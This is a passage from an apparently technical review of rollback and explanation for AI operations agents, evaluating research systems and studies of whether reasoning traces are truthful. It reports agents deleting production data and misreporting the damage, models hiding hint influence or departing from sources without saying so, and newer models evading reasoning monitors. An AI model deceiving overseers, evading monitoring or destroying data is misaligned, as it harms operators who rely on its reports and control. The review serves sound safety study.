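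The other alternative is to fix forward, which means deploying a patch that corrects the fault and leaves everything else in place. Google's engineers want AI to generate such patches during incidents, but their paper reports no results for them. A patch requires a correct diagnosis, whereas a rollback requires only knowing that an earlier version worked. The patch is also another change, made under pressure. There is therefore little reason yet to prefer AI-generated patches when a flag is available or when few changes have shipped since the fault.

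### The checkout repair as a saga

Suppose the agent handles the slow checkout with four actions, and its restart produces duplicate orders as before. The last two rows in this table list effects that the restart causes in other systems.

| Step | What could take it back | Class |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁: move half the traffic to another data centre | Move it back | Reversible |
| *T*₂: return checkout to the previous release | Install the new release again | Reversible |
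| *T*₃: restart the servers | Ask customers to confirm interrupted orders | Compensable |
| *T*₄: delete the backlog of half-finished orders | Nothing, unless the agent copied it first | Irreversible |
| Billing charges some cards twice | Refund the second charge | Compensable |
| The email service sends a second confirmation | Send a correction | Compensable |

Keeping a copy of the backlog would be an easy way to make *T*₄ reversible. How to classify emails is debatable. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow, while *Atomix* treats it as irreversible. Either classification is reasonable for a shop's confirmation email, but no correction can compensate for an email that reveals a password.

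If the saga contains only the agent's own actions, running the compensations in reverse order will restore the traffic and the release but leave customers charged twice. The refunds happen only if the plan also includes billing's response to a restart. This is another use for the dependency map that an agent needs before it acts.

The agent also cannot always tell whether a refund went through. If its request returns an error, the payment company may have refused the refund, or paid it but its reply was lost. Asking again could refund the customer twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an agent cannot solve this by keeping its own log of requests, because the receiver must recognise the repeat. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the payment company ignore a second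 copy. Keys on the original charges would have prevented many of the duplicates, provided that each retry carried the same key as the order it repeated.

### How much harm accumulates

Rollback limits how long harm continues. If an action causes harm at a constant rate *h*, the total is

*H* = *h* × (*D* + *R*)

where *D* is the time until someone or something detects the problem and *R* is the time from detection until the harm stops. Suppose the restart leads to 20 duplicate charges a minute. The table uses Brown and Patterson's two restore times, 590 seconds and 8 seconds, to show how much speed matters.

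| Detection delay | Restore time | Duplicate charges |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 590 seconds | 497 |
| 15 minutes | 8 seconds | 303 |
| 1 minute | 590 seconds | 217 |
| 1 minute | 8 seconds | 23 |

If detection takes 15 minutes, making the restore more than 70 times as fast prevents only 39% of the duplicate charges. Even an instant restore would leave 300. A shop in this position would gain more from an alert on duplicate charges than from a faster rollback tool.

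*R* must also include the time people spend finding a usable copy and deciding to use it, which accounted for most of the delay at PocketOS. If retries keep an overload going after the agent has reversed its action, *R* extends until the overload ends. The formula counts only new duplicates, so it leaves out the time that customers who have already paid twice spend waiting for refunds.

### When each compensation usually works

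A long saga can be unreliable even if every part of it is fairly reliable. Suppose a repair has ten compensations, each of which succeeds 98% of the time, and their failures are independent. The probability that all ten succeed is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18% of such rollbacks would leave at least one thing uncorrected. For all ten to succeed 99% of the time, each would need a success rate of about 99.9%.

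Retrying helps if failures are random. With one independent retry, each compensation succeeds 99.96% of the time, and all ten succeed in 99.6% of cases. But a retry is safe only if repeating the action does no harm, which brings back the problem of the double refund. Failures are also rarely independent. An expired password could block all ten compensations, and a bug will usually make the retry fail too.

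A rollback can require many more compensations than the agent's plan had steps. Refunding 497 duplicate charges takes 497 compensations, and if each one has a 98% chance of success, about ten customers would not get their money back without further work. The shop needs a list of those customers more than a message saying that the rollback is complete.

### What a rollback mechanism needs

The mechanism needs a handle for every action, recorded when the agent acts. A handle is the information needed to reverse the action, such as the identifier of a charge or the location of a copied backlog. Garcia-Molina and Salem's system logs the handle at the end of each step. Ding and colleagues argue that without such a record, rollback is impossible even in principle, because nobody can tell which effects came from which decision. An audit record can hold the handles if it survives the failure and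 the recovery tool can read it.

Rollback also needs an order. Reversing the most recent step first is a sensible default, since later steps often depend on earlier ones. When one process starts another that runs in parallel, Garcia-Molina and Salem require the system to compensate for the second process's work before reversing any steps the first completed prior to starting it. The same rule would suit an agent that delegates work to others. But strict reverse order is not always right. At the shop, it would send the correction email before the refund, and if the refund then failed, the correction would be false too. The shop should first stop new duplicates, then refund the charges, and email customers only after the refunds succeed.

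Someone has to test the compensations, preferably on a copy of the system where other users have made changes between the action and its reversal. A test without those changes will miss mistakes like restoring the old seat count. Brown and Patterson's recovery tool replayed requests with the same code that handled them every day, so that bugs would show up before an emergency. Testing matters even more when a language model writes the compensations, as in SagaLLM, a research system that *POLAR* describes.

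Finally, the mechanism must flag any action it cannot undo before the agent takes it. *Cordon* (2026), another transaction design for agents, separates local changes, which it can undo, from effects such as messages and network requests. Before releasing an effect, it must check whether the effect is still on hold and whether the agent is authorized to cause it. The shop could apply the same check before the order backlog is deleted and require either a copy or an engineer's approval. If an action remains irreversible after such precautions, a rollback requirement offers no protection against it, so the decision to let an agent take it must rest on tight permissions, prior approval or evidence that the agent gets it right.

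## Experiments: how well agent rollback works

Several research groups have built rollback into agents, and in most of their tests it helped considerably. Agents that could undo a failed attempt finished more tasks and reversed damage they would otherwise have left in place. The tests used simulated clouds and project folders, where one program could restore nearly everything that mattered.

### A rule against making things worse

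STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a group of four agents that repairs cloud systems without human help. One agent detects the failure, one diagnoses it, one carries out repairs, and one undoes repairs that fail. The first two have read-only access. Ordinary program code decides which agent runs next.

Repairs follow a rule called transactional no-regression, under which a failed repair must not leave the system worse than before. This requires a number for how bad things are. The severity of a state *s* is

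µ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

where |*A*| is the number of alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments (such as a latency target), |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines, and each *w* a positive weight. A complete crash has infinite severity. Every repair is a transaction with three steps:

1. The repair agent records the current state, *p*.
2. It runs a sequence of commands, which leaves the system in state *q*.
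3. If µ(*q*) ≤ µ(*p*), the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores *p*.

If severity was *b* when STRATUS detected the failure, it can never exceed *b* between transactions. The proof is short. Reading changes nothing, a repair that stays in place cannot have raised severity, and a reversed repair returns the system to where it started. It depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent writes at a time. STRATUS enforces this with a lock.
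- Undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse, or replaces them. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.
- A transaction has a maximum length, which Chen and colleagues set at 20 commands.

Kubernetes makes the second assumption easier to meet. It stores a description of how each resource should look and keeps adjusting the system to match. STRATUS saves the old description before each change. To roll back, it reinstates the saved descriptions in reverse order, so it restores only the resources the agent changed.

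The guarantee doesn't stop severity from rising while a repair is under way. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a bad program image, and severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30 before undo brings it back to 15. Customers are exposed to these intermediate states, even though the other agents never see them. The 20-command limit also doesn't restrict how long the commands can take.

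Adding all alerts and broken targets into one severity number can also hide new damage. Suppose the shop's checkout has two alerts and one broken latency target, and all the weights are 1, so severity is 3. The agent's restart clears all three but produces duplicate charges, which trigger a billing alert. Severity is now 1, so STRATUS would keep the restart. A stricter rule could forbid severity from rising in any single system, but it would catch this error only if the billing alert fired before the transaction ended.

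### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks that inject faults into emulated cloud systems. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 problems in AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the next best agent. In ITBench it fixed 9 of 18, while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. The 9.2% figure comes from the ITBench paper, so the two agents may not have been tested under identical conditions.

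The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Repeated attempts, no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Repeated attempts, with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

In AIOpsLab, most of the improvement came from undo. Without it, each new attempt started in the state left by the last failure, and the extra attempts solved only one more problem. This is good evidence for Hochstein's fear that an agent will make an incident worse through a series of failed repairs, and for undo as a remedy.

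Undo made no difference to STRATUS's success rate on ITBench. STRATUS solved eight of the problems by restarting the failing programs. This worked because the tool that injected the faults did not recognise the replacements, so the faults disappeared. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work on real faults such as misconfigurations. The benchmark was therefore a poor test of undo, and the 50% success rate probably overstates how well STRATUS repairs persistent faults.

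The STRATUS paper argues that undo would still have been useful in ITBench, because failed repairs can leave side effects that trigger no alert. That is true of repairs that STRATUS reverses. But a repair that clears the original alert stays in place, along with any undetected side effects, because the severity formula doesn't count side effects that trigger no alert.

The choice of measurements matters for the same reason. In one AIOpsLab problem, every program appeared healthy while 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS kept working on the fault only because it sends test requests in addition to checking alerts and component health.

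Undo and retry were slow. STRATUS spent an average of 812 seconds and $0.88 on each AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for the next best agent. An average run, at 13.5 minutes, would use up three months' downtime allowance at 99.99% availability. However, six of the nine successful repairs took less than four minutes, while the four failures took between 22 and 35 minutes each. If STRATUS had handed every unsolved problem to an engineer after five minutes, it would have kept those six repairs and avoided most of the time spent on failures.

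Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and success fell to between 33% and 56% when the researchers raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and probably need fewer attempts, which would reduce the benefit of undo on problems this simple.

### Holding changes until a person commits them

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of file misuse, then built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between an agent and the disk and has three mechanisms.

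**Staging** keeps the agent's changes in a separate store. The agent sees its files as changed, but the real ones stay the same until a person reviews and commits the changes, because the agent cannot commit them itself.

YoloFS takes a snapshot of the state after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, and it can recover the abandoned changes if going back was a mistake.

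**Progressive permission** deals with actions that nobody can undo, such as reading a password. When a command tries to open a file the user hasn't set a rule for, YoloFS pauses the command and prompts the user for permission. The user can save the answer as a rule. The agent can't avoid the rule by typing a different command, because the rule applies to the file and not to the command's wording.

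To test whether agents would notice hidden damage, the researchers wrote 11 small projects containing commands with misleading names. One "lint" command, which should only check code for errors, deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allowed the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other task, it decompiled the program and consulted the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it.

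The list of changes may have helped as much as the ability to roll back. In one task, the agent saw that a code formatter had deleted documentation, returned to the previous snapshot, and only then read the script. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because Claude Code without YoloFS had neither feature.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent considered this normal for a deployment.
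- An installer overwrote the project's settings with default values, which the agent called safe and expected.
- A tool for fixing configuration files reset them, and the agent took the new values for corrections.

Better visibility into the commands would probably not have helped. The deployment script was short and readable, while the agent corrected some of the tasks that involved compiled programs. The problem was that the agent didn't know what the user wanted to keep. Operational agents will often face the same problem, because a configuration change can look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know why the old value was there.

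YoloFS still held the changes in all three tasks, so a user could have rejected them. Zhong and colleagues therefore count harm as prevented in all 11 tasks. But a program simulated the user in these tests, and the survey by Wu and colleagues found that many developers often approve agent actions without looking closely.

The second test measured how much YoloFS interrupts ordinary work. It consisted of 112 single file operations, such as copying or deleting, some of them outside the project folder.

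| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot (GitHub) | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini (Google) | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code. Codex did equally well without it by running commands in a sandbox and asking only when a command had to run outside it. The count includes only the times an agent had to wait for the user, so it leaves out the final review before a commit. One review of a complete list may well be easier than answering many separate prompts, but the test did not measure that.

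The performance overhead was small. File reading and writing stayed within about 2% of normal speed, and committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

Staging is best for work that can wait. If an agent's traffic shift sits in a queue for review, checkout customers keep waiting too.

### Going back with a lesson

An agent that returns to an earlier point can easily repeat its mistake, because the restored conversation contains no record of it. Two systems restore both the environment and the conversation but keep a lesson from the failed attempt.

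Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save a checkpoint at each point where the model makes a decision:

*d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the agent's context (its instructions, conversation and tool results), and *s*ₜ is the state of its project folder. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind restores the context and folder together, then adds the note to the context. It reads the results of earlier steps from a log instead of rerunning those steps.

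The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements that a program checked in order. After every submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed. A run ended in failure after five consecutive submissions missed the same requirement.

| Strategy after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
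| Carry on, with a monitor that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a library for astronomy files and preserve six deliberately faulty test files. It repaired the library, then ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. When it continued from there, it could not recreate the originals. Restarting the task restored them but discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the tool, changed the setting and completed the task.

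The monitor, a small language model that judged each action before it was taken, nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate. An automatic gate that blocks too much can evidently keep an agent from completing many of its tasks. However, the test measured completed tasks, not how much harm the monitor prevented.

The gain from AgentRewind may be smaller on other work. The researchers built these tasks themselves, and many included routine operations that destroy something the agent needs later. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. Rewinding also often failed to rescue a run that was already stuck. From the same 50 failed states, agents with AgentRewind completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents that carried on without rewinding.

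Zhuang and colleagues set no overall limit on time, steps or tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). They measured the length of a run in model and tool calls, which only roughly indicates how long the run takes or how much it costs. Adapting AgentRewind to a new agent took 150 to 300 lines of code.

AgentRewind relies on the agent to realise that it is stuck. That is a weakness, since in most of the misuse reports where the agent's reaction was clear, it had carried on as if nothing had happened. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, therefore add a reviewer, a separate use of a language model that inspects the agent's progress. It does so when the agent asks, and also on a schedule. After each review that lets the agent continue, the number of steps until the next one is

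*L* = *L*min + (1 − ρ)(*L*max − *L*min)

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how urgent another look seems. If the shortest and longest intervals were 5 and 25 steps, an urgency of 0.8 would bring the next review after nine steps.

If the reviewer decides to roll back, the system first narrows the search to the part of the run that probably caused the failure. It then looks there for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

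Yu and colleagues also control what the agent remembers after a rollback. The memory holds the goal, general knowledge about the environment, milestones from past attempts and the reason for the latest failure. They leave out claims about the present state, because rollback may have made them false. In the shop, the agent would remember that restarting half the servers at once overloads the rest, but not that the order backlog has been copied. Rollback may have undone the copying, and an agent that still believed the backlog was copied could delete the only copy.

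This method, called rollback-induced reflection, raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives on three benchmarks. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best recovery policy with all these options is at least as good as the best one with fewer, because it has more choices. The proof doesn't guarantee that a real reviewer will choose well. The reviews and the search for a checkpoint require extra model calls, which add cost and delay during an incident.

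### What a partial restore leaves behind

Zhuang and colleagues tested what happens when AgentRewind restores only some of the state. The GPT-5.4 results are probably the paper's most useful for anyone buying a rollback feature.

| What the agent got back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and context, plus a note | 87.8% |
| Files and a note, with the context left as it was | 65.9% |
| Nothing (it carried on) | 62.2% |
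| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context and a note, with the files left as they were | 43.9% |

Two of the three partial versions did worse than no rollback. The worst restored the agent's context but left the files changed, so the context no longer matched the files. A product that rewinds only an operational agent's conversation would create the same mismatch.

Even the full version of AgentRewind skips certain files, including those that typically hold passwords and local settings. The installer in the YoloFS test overwrote a file of this kind, and AgentRewind would not have restored it.

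Parts of the agent's own state can also survive a rollback. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that a complete rollback must cover the prompt, the session history, long-term memory and a cache on the server that runs the model. The cache stores intermediate calculations for text the model has already read, so it doesn't have to repeat them. The paper cites a study of seven families of open-weight models in which leftovers in this cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the abandoned text no longer appeared in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

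Shah and Kathrotia expect this fault mainly where a server keeps one session open throughout the rollback. The fault would be hard to investigate, since a log of prompts would not show any of the text that influenced the decision.

### From test systems to live operations

A real repair changes more kinds of state than any of these systems restores. The table compares three of the systems with the parts of the checkout repair.

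| Part of the repair | STRATUS | YoloFS | AgentRewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release version and number of servers | Restores | Does not cover | Does not cover |
| Files the agent edits | Moves deleted files to a backup | Restores | Restores most files in one folder |
| Running programs | Kubernetes adjusts them to the restored settings | Does not cover | Does not cover |
| Orders in a live database | May need separate compensation | Does not cover a remote database | Does not cover a remote database |
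| The agent's context | Restores in part | Does not cover | Restores |
| Card charges and emails | Does not cover | Does not cover | Does not cover |

Combining the systems would fill several of the gaps, but their checkpoints would have to match. Otherwise the agent's context could end up out of sync with its files, and agents in that state did very badly in AgentRewind's tests.

None of these experiments tested what happens when other people change the same system during a repair. STRATUS's lock applies only to its own agents, so if an engineer changed the same Kubernetes resource during the repair, undo could restore its old description and erase the engineer's work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cannot handle simultaneous writers. YoloFS gives each agent a separate view of the files but leaves other software to resolve conflicts between those views.

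*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a design for repairs that run in parallel. The agent can choose from only seven kinds of action, and ordinary software checks each plan for scope and conflicts before it runs. If the software rejects a plan, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try again up to three times. This design fits the rival claim, because its safety comes from hard limits and doesn't depend on trusting the agent.

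The experiments also did not include systems with several independent owners. The closest test is *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot in which agents changed a network that several customers shared. Agents became more reliable when they could use higher-level commands that included transactions, but the rate of damage to other customers did not change. The network already kept customers' traffic apart, which limited the damage. With four to 20 runs per condition, the result is only suggestive. It also supports the rival claim, but the shop cannot isolate checkout from billing in the same way, since billing needs checkout's orders.

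None of the four rollback systems offers a tested remedy for external effects such as charges and emails. Chen and colleagues accept that interactions with outside systems may need more elaborate compensation than their undo provides. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which holding back external actions until they were checked reduced irreversible mistakes. *Atomix* and *Cordon* also take this approach.

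Evidence from live services is even scarcer. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 operations systems built on language models. Only two could make changes, and neither came with a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, also finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

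Researchers could test much of what is missing without risking a live service. They could run copies of checkout and billing under separate control, with a simulated payment company that rejects requests to roll back its records. While the agent repaired checkout, a second program would make legitimate changes to the same servers. After the rollback, they would count the customers still charged twice and the legitimate changes lost, and measure how long the shop took to recover.

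## Experiments: whether explanations prevent bad actions

Rollback starts after an action has begun to do damage, whereas an explanation could prevent the action. To do so, the explanation has to accurately describe why the agent chose the action, an engineer has to check it in time, and the check has to lead to a better decision. Suppose the explanation of a bad action reveals the problem 80% of the time, an engineer checks 80% of those explanations, and 80% of the checks end in a rejection. Explanations would then stop only about half of bad actions (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). These rates are invented, because researchers have studied whether explanations are accurate far more than whether they change decisions.

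### Hints that models follow without mentioning

To test whether a reasoning trace is truthful, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a remark about which one the user prefers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it, so a truthful trace should mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. An earlier study that Young cites found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model's family and training predicted the acknowledgment rate better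 than its size did, so a team can't assume that a larger model's explanations are more truthful.

These percentages are approximate. When Young classified the same cases in three different ways, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Engineers often see only an agent's final message, which may leave out even more than its reasoning trace. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of their visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, describes this gap as approximate. A trace can also contain a keyword without stating that the hint affected the answer. But the gap is large enough that a team investigating an agent's mistake should read the trace as well as the summary in the chat channel.

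In the shop, an alert titled "Checkout memory high" could act as a hint that steers the agent towards a restart, while the agent describes the restart in its trace as the result of a careful comparison. Young also cites a test in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If operational agents behave similarly, they will mention a suspicious instruction in their traces much more reliably than an ordinary alert that happens to mislead them. Exam questions are very different from live incidents, so none of these rates should be applied directly to operations.

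### Evidence without planted hints

Models also leave things out of their explanations when nobody has planted a clue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing details of a prompt and observing whether the answer changes. It found traces that omitted important parts of a decision. It also cites work in which frontier models answered "yes" when asked whether X was greater than Y and also whether Y was greater than X, and gave reasoning to support each answer.

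*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research which found that some reasoning traces continue long after the model has settled on its answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be truthful when the model needs it to reach the answer. An agent's account of a long, difficult diagnosis may therefore be more reliable than its reasons for a routine restart, which it could have chosen without any written reasoning.

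*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were supposed to stay faithful to a given source. In 65.1% of its traces, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was departing from the source without saying so. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3% of its traces. These are older models, but the Claude result suggests a risk for operations. An agent told to follow a written repair procedure could give a responsible-sounding argument that the procedure is out of date, and might convince an engineer who had not seen the original instruction.

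### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Explanations can be incomplete and still useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's judgement of a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The gain is

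*G* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it. A gain of 1 means that the explanation makes every prediction correct, and a negative gain means that it misleads.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. If an observer would predict an agent correctly 80% of the time without explanations, a gain of 30% would raise that to 86%. Models' explanations of their own answers also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

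However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

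An operational agent could mislead engineers in the same way. Suppose it says it rolled back a release because rollback is safer than altering data. An engineer might take this for a general rule, give the agent write access to the database, and then find that it doesn't follow the rule there. Tests on varied incidents would be a better basis for deciding whether to grant that access.

### The newest models

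Reasoning traces may be getting less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026 about monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning.

| Model | Developer's assessment of monitorability | Ability to control what appears in its reasoning |
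|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Substantially lower than for earlier models | Substantially higher than for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Growing concerns about Mythos-class models | Slightly higher than for Mythos Preview, with the most effective prompt |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | Harder than for earlier models, though the text is still legible and informative | No higher than for Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal length |

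GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. According to news reports, its design lets it do more of its reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not fully confirmed this.

OpenAI found that models of this class could evade the software that monitors their reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed them to do so. It has seen no evidence of models hiding reasoning inside unrelated text. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model can evidently become better behaved and harder to check at the same time. That could be an acceptable tradeoff under the rival claim, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on explanations.

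No developer reports a comprehensive set of truthfulness tests. Davies and Bearman want tests for three faults:

- The model chooses an answer and then writes reasons to justify it. Planted hints can reveal this.
- The text helps the model compute an answer but doesn't show how it did so. Researchers can look for this by altering or removing parts of the trace and measuring how much the answers suffer.
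- The exact wording carries a hidden code. If so, performance should drop when researchers reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning.

Training can also make traces worse. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a model's reasoning creates pressure to hide bad intentions rather than change its behaviour. Training an agent to write more reassuring explanations could therefore make them less truthful.

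Even so, traces can be useful as warnings. OpenAI believes its monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Traces are a good reason to stop an agent when they look worrying, but only a weak reason to let it continue when they look fine. The governance specialists who called traces a "gold-mine" in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* were thinking of debugging, where an engineer can test each lead before relying on it.

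### Equally good predictions, different reasons

AIOps researchers met a related problem before the field moved to language models. In *Towards a Consistent Interpretation of AIOps Models*, Lyu, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2021) trained seven kinds of machine learning model to predict which jobs would fail in a Google computing cluster and which hard drives would fail at Backblaze, a storage company. To find out which factors a model relied on, they shuffled the values of one factor at a time and measured how much the predictions got worse.

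They then compared the models' rankings of the factors on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). On the Google data, the median agreement was 0.81 within the best-performing group of models and between 0.47 and 0.53 within the three weaker groups. The Backblaze results were less clear, probably because nearly all of those models performed well.

Retraining a model could also change which factors ranked highest. Drawing a new random sample from the same data changed the rankings most. The rankings were identical only when the researchers fixed every random choice in training. Fixing those choices makes an explanation repeatable but not necessarily right.

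Lyu and colleagues describe a hypothetical engineer, Lei, whose analysts blame a job's failures on a competing job from another team. When Lei retrains the model with the same code and data, the competing job no longer ranks as an important factor, so Lei has no basis for asking the other team to reschedule its work. Even a consistent ranking would only show that the competing job was associated with the failures, not that it caused them.

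A team can run an agent's diagnosis several times and treat disagreement between runs about the cause as a warning to investigate further. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every run may follow the same misleading alert.

### Accounts requested after the event

When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model writes a new answer from the text it can still see, which doesn't include the internal calculations that produced the original action. If the session log is incomplete, the model may fill the gap with something plausible. The wording of the question can also influence the answer. "Why did you ignore the rule?" invites the agent to agree that it noticed the rule and ignored it, when it may have lost track of the rule hours earlier.

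The results from Mayne and colleagues give these accounts only limited support, because the models in their experiment explained each answer as they gave it. The experiment did not test explanations given hours after an action, when the model had learned that the action destroyed a database. In some reported incidents, agents also misreported the damage they had done.

A replay provides better evidence because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. In the PocketOS case, the agent claimed it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging system. Engineers could give the same agent a copy of the original environment with the volume clearly labelled as production, and run the task many times. If it deleted the volume just as often as without the label, the guess about staging could not be the main reason. This is the same approach as changing a detail of a prompt to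 see whether the answer changes.

### Evidence an engineer can re-run

During an incident, an engineer can check claims about the live system, but can't check a trace against the model's internal calculations. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic tool at Huawei that supplies claims about the live system.

1. Ordinary software samples the logs and groups similar lines together.
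2. It separates errors from successes and compares how often each value, such as a server address or an app version, appears in the two groups.
3. It flags a value that appears in more than 1% of the errors and is more than three times as common there as among the successes.
4. A language model receives the flagged values and writes a ranked list of possible causes.
5. The report lists the log patterns and the exact percentages, without letting the model rephrase them.

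In one example, a server address appeared in 15.3% of the error lines and in none of the successes. An engineer can rerun the query behind this finding in under 30 seconds. Checking a paragraph of free text takes longer, because the engineer must first work out which measurements would support it.

The researchers ran Log-Insight ten times on each of 11 past incidents. The correct cause was among its top three in over 90% of the 110 runs and missing from the list in four. A run took 27 seconds on average.

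Some of the mistakes show the limits of checkable evidence. In several incidents, the software passed the right signal to the language model, but the model ranked a more interesting explanation above it, typically when the true cause was an obscure error code. An engineer who checked only the percentages behind the top-ranked cause might have found them all correct and still drawn the wrong conclusion. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues are testing two remedies. One makes the model match each claim to its evidence before it writes the report, and the other has a second model check that the ranking follows the statistics.

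The percentages also show association, not cause. A new app version might be common among the errors only because its users are in the region with the failing server. The researchers acknowledge that slowdowns may need different statistics, so this method might miss the shop's checkout problem until requests began to fail outright.

Operations staff at Huawei said they adopted the tool mainly because they could verify the evidence. That fits the demand for cited evidence in the practitioner surveys, but it comes from informal feedback. Nobody compared engineers who had the evidence with those who had only the conclusions.

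### Ratings of OpsAgent's reports

In *OpsAgent*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked engineers to rate explanations directly. The OpsAgent system diagnoses incidents at the computer maker Lenovo. One agent works out when the fault began, another identifies its type, and a third finds the component responsible. Each agent then reviews the other two, and the final report includes their reasoning and criticisms.

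OpsAgent handled 10,492 incidents over 53 days. Three on-call engineers who use the system rated the reports for a random sample of 150 incidents on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Quality | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.7 |
| Consistency | 4.6 |
| Clarity | 4.3 |
| Rationality | 4.0 |

The scores are good, but three engineers are too few to represent on-call engineers in general. Luo and colleagues don't report how closely the three agreed. If each rated every report, one person scoring a quality one point lower on every report would reduce its mean by 0.33, which is more than the gap between clarity and rationality. The engineers also had no reports from another tool or a colleague for comparison.

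A more serious limitation is that the ratings don't show whether engineers could recognise a wrong report. OpsAgent's diagnoses were 84% accurate overall, so about 24 of the 150 were probably wrong, but the paper gives no separate scores for those. If these scored nearly as high as the rest, the reports were persuasive whether or not they were right.

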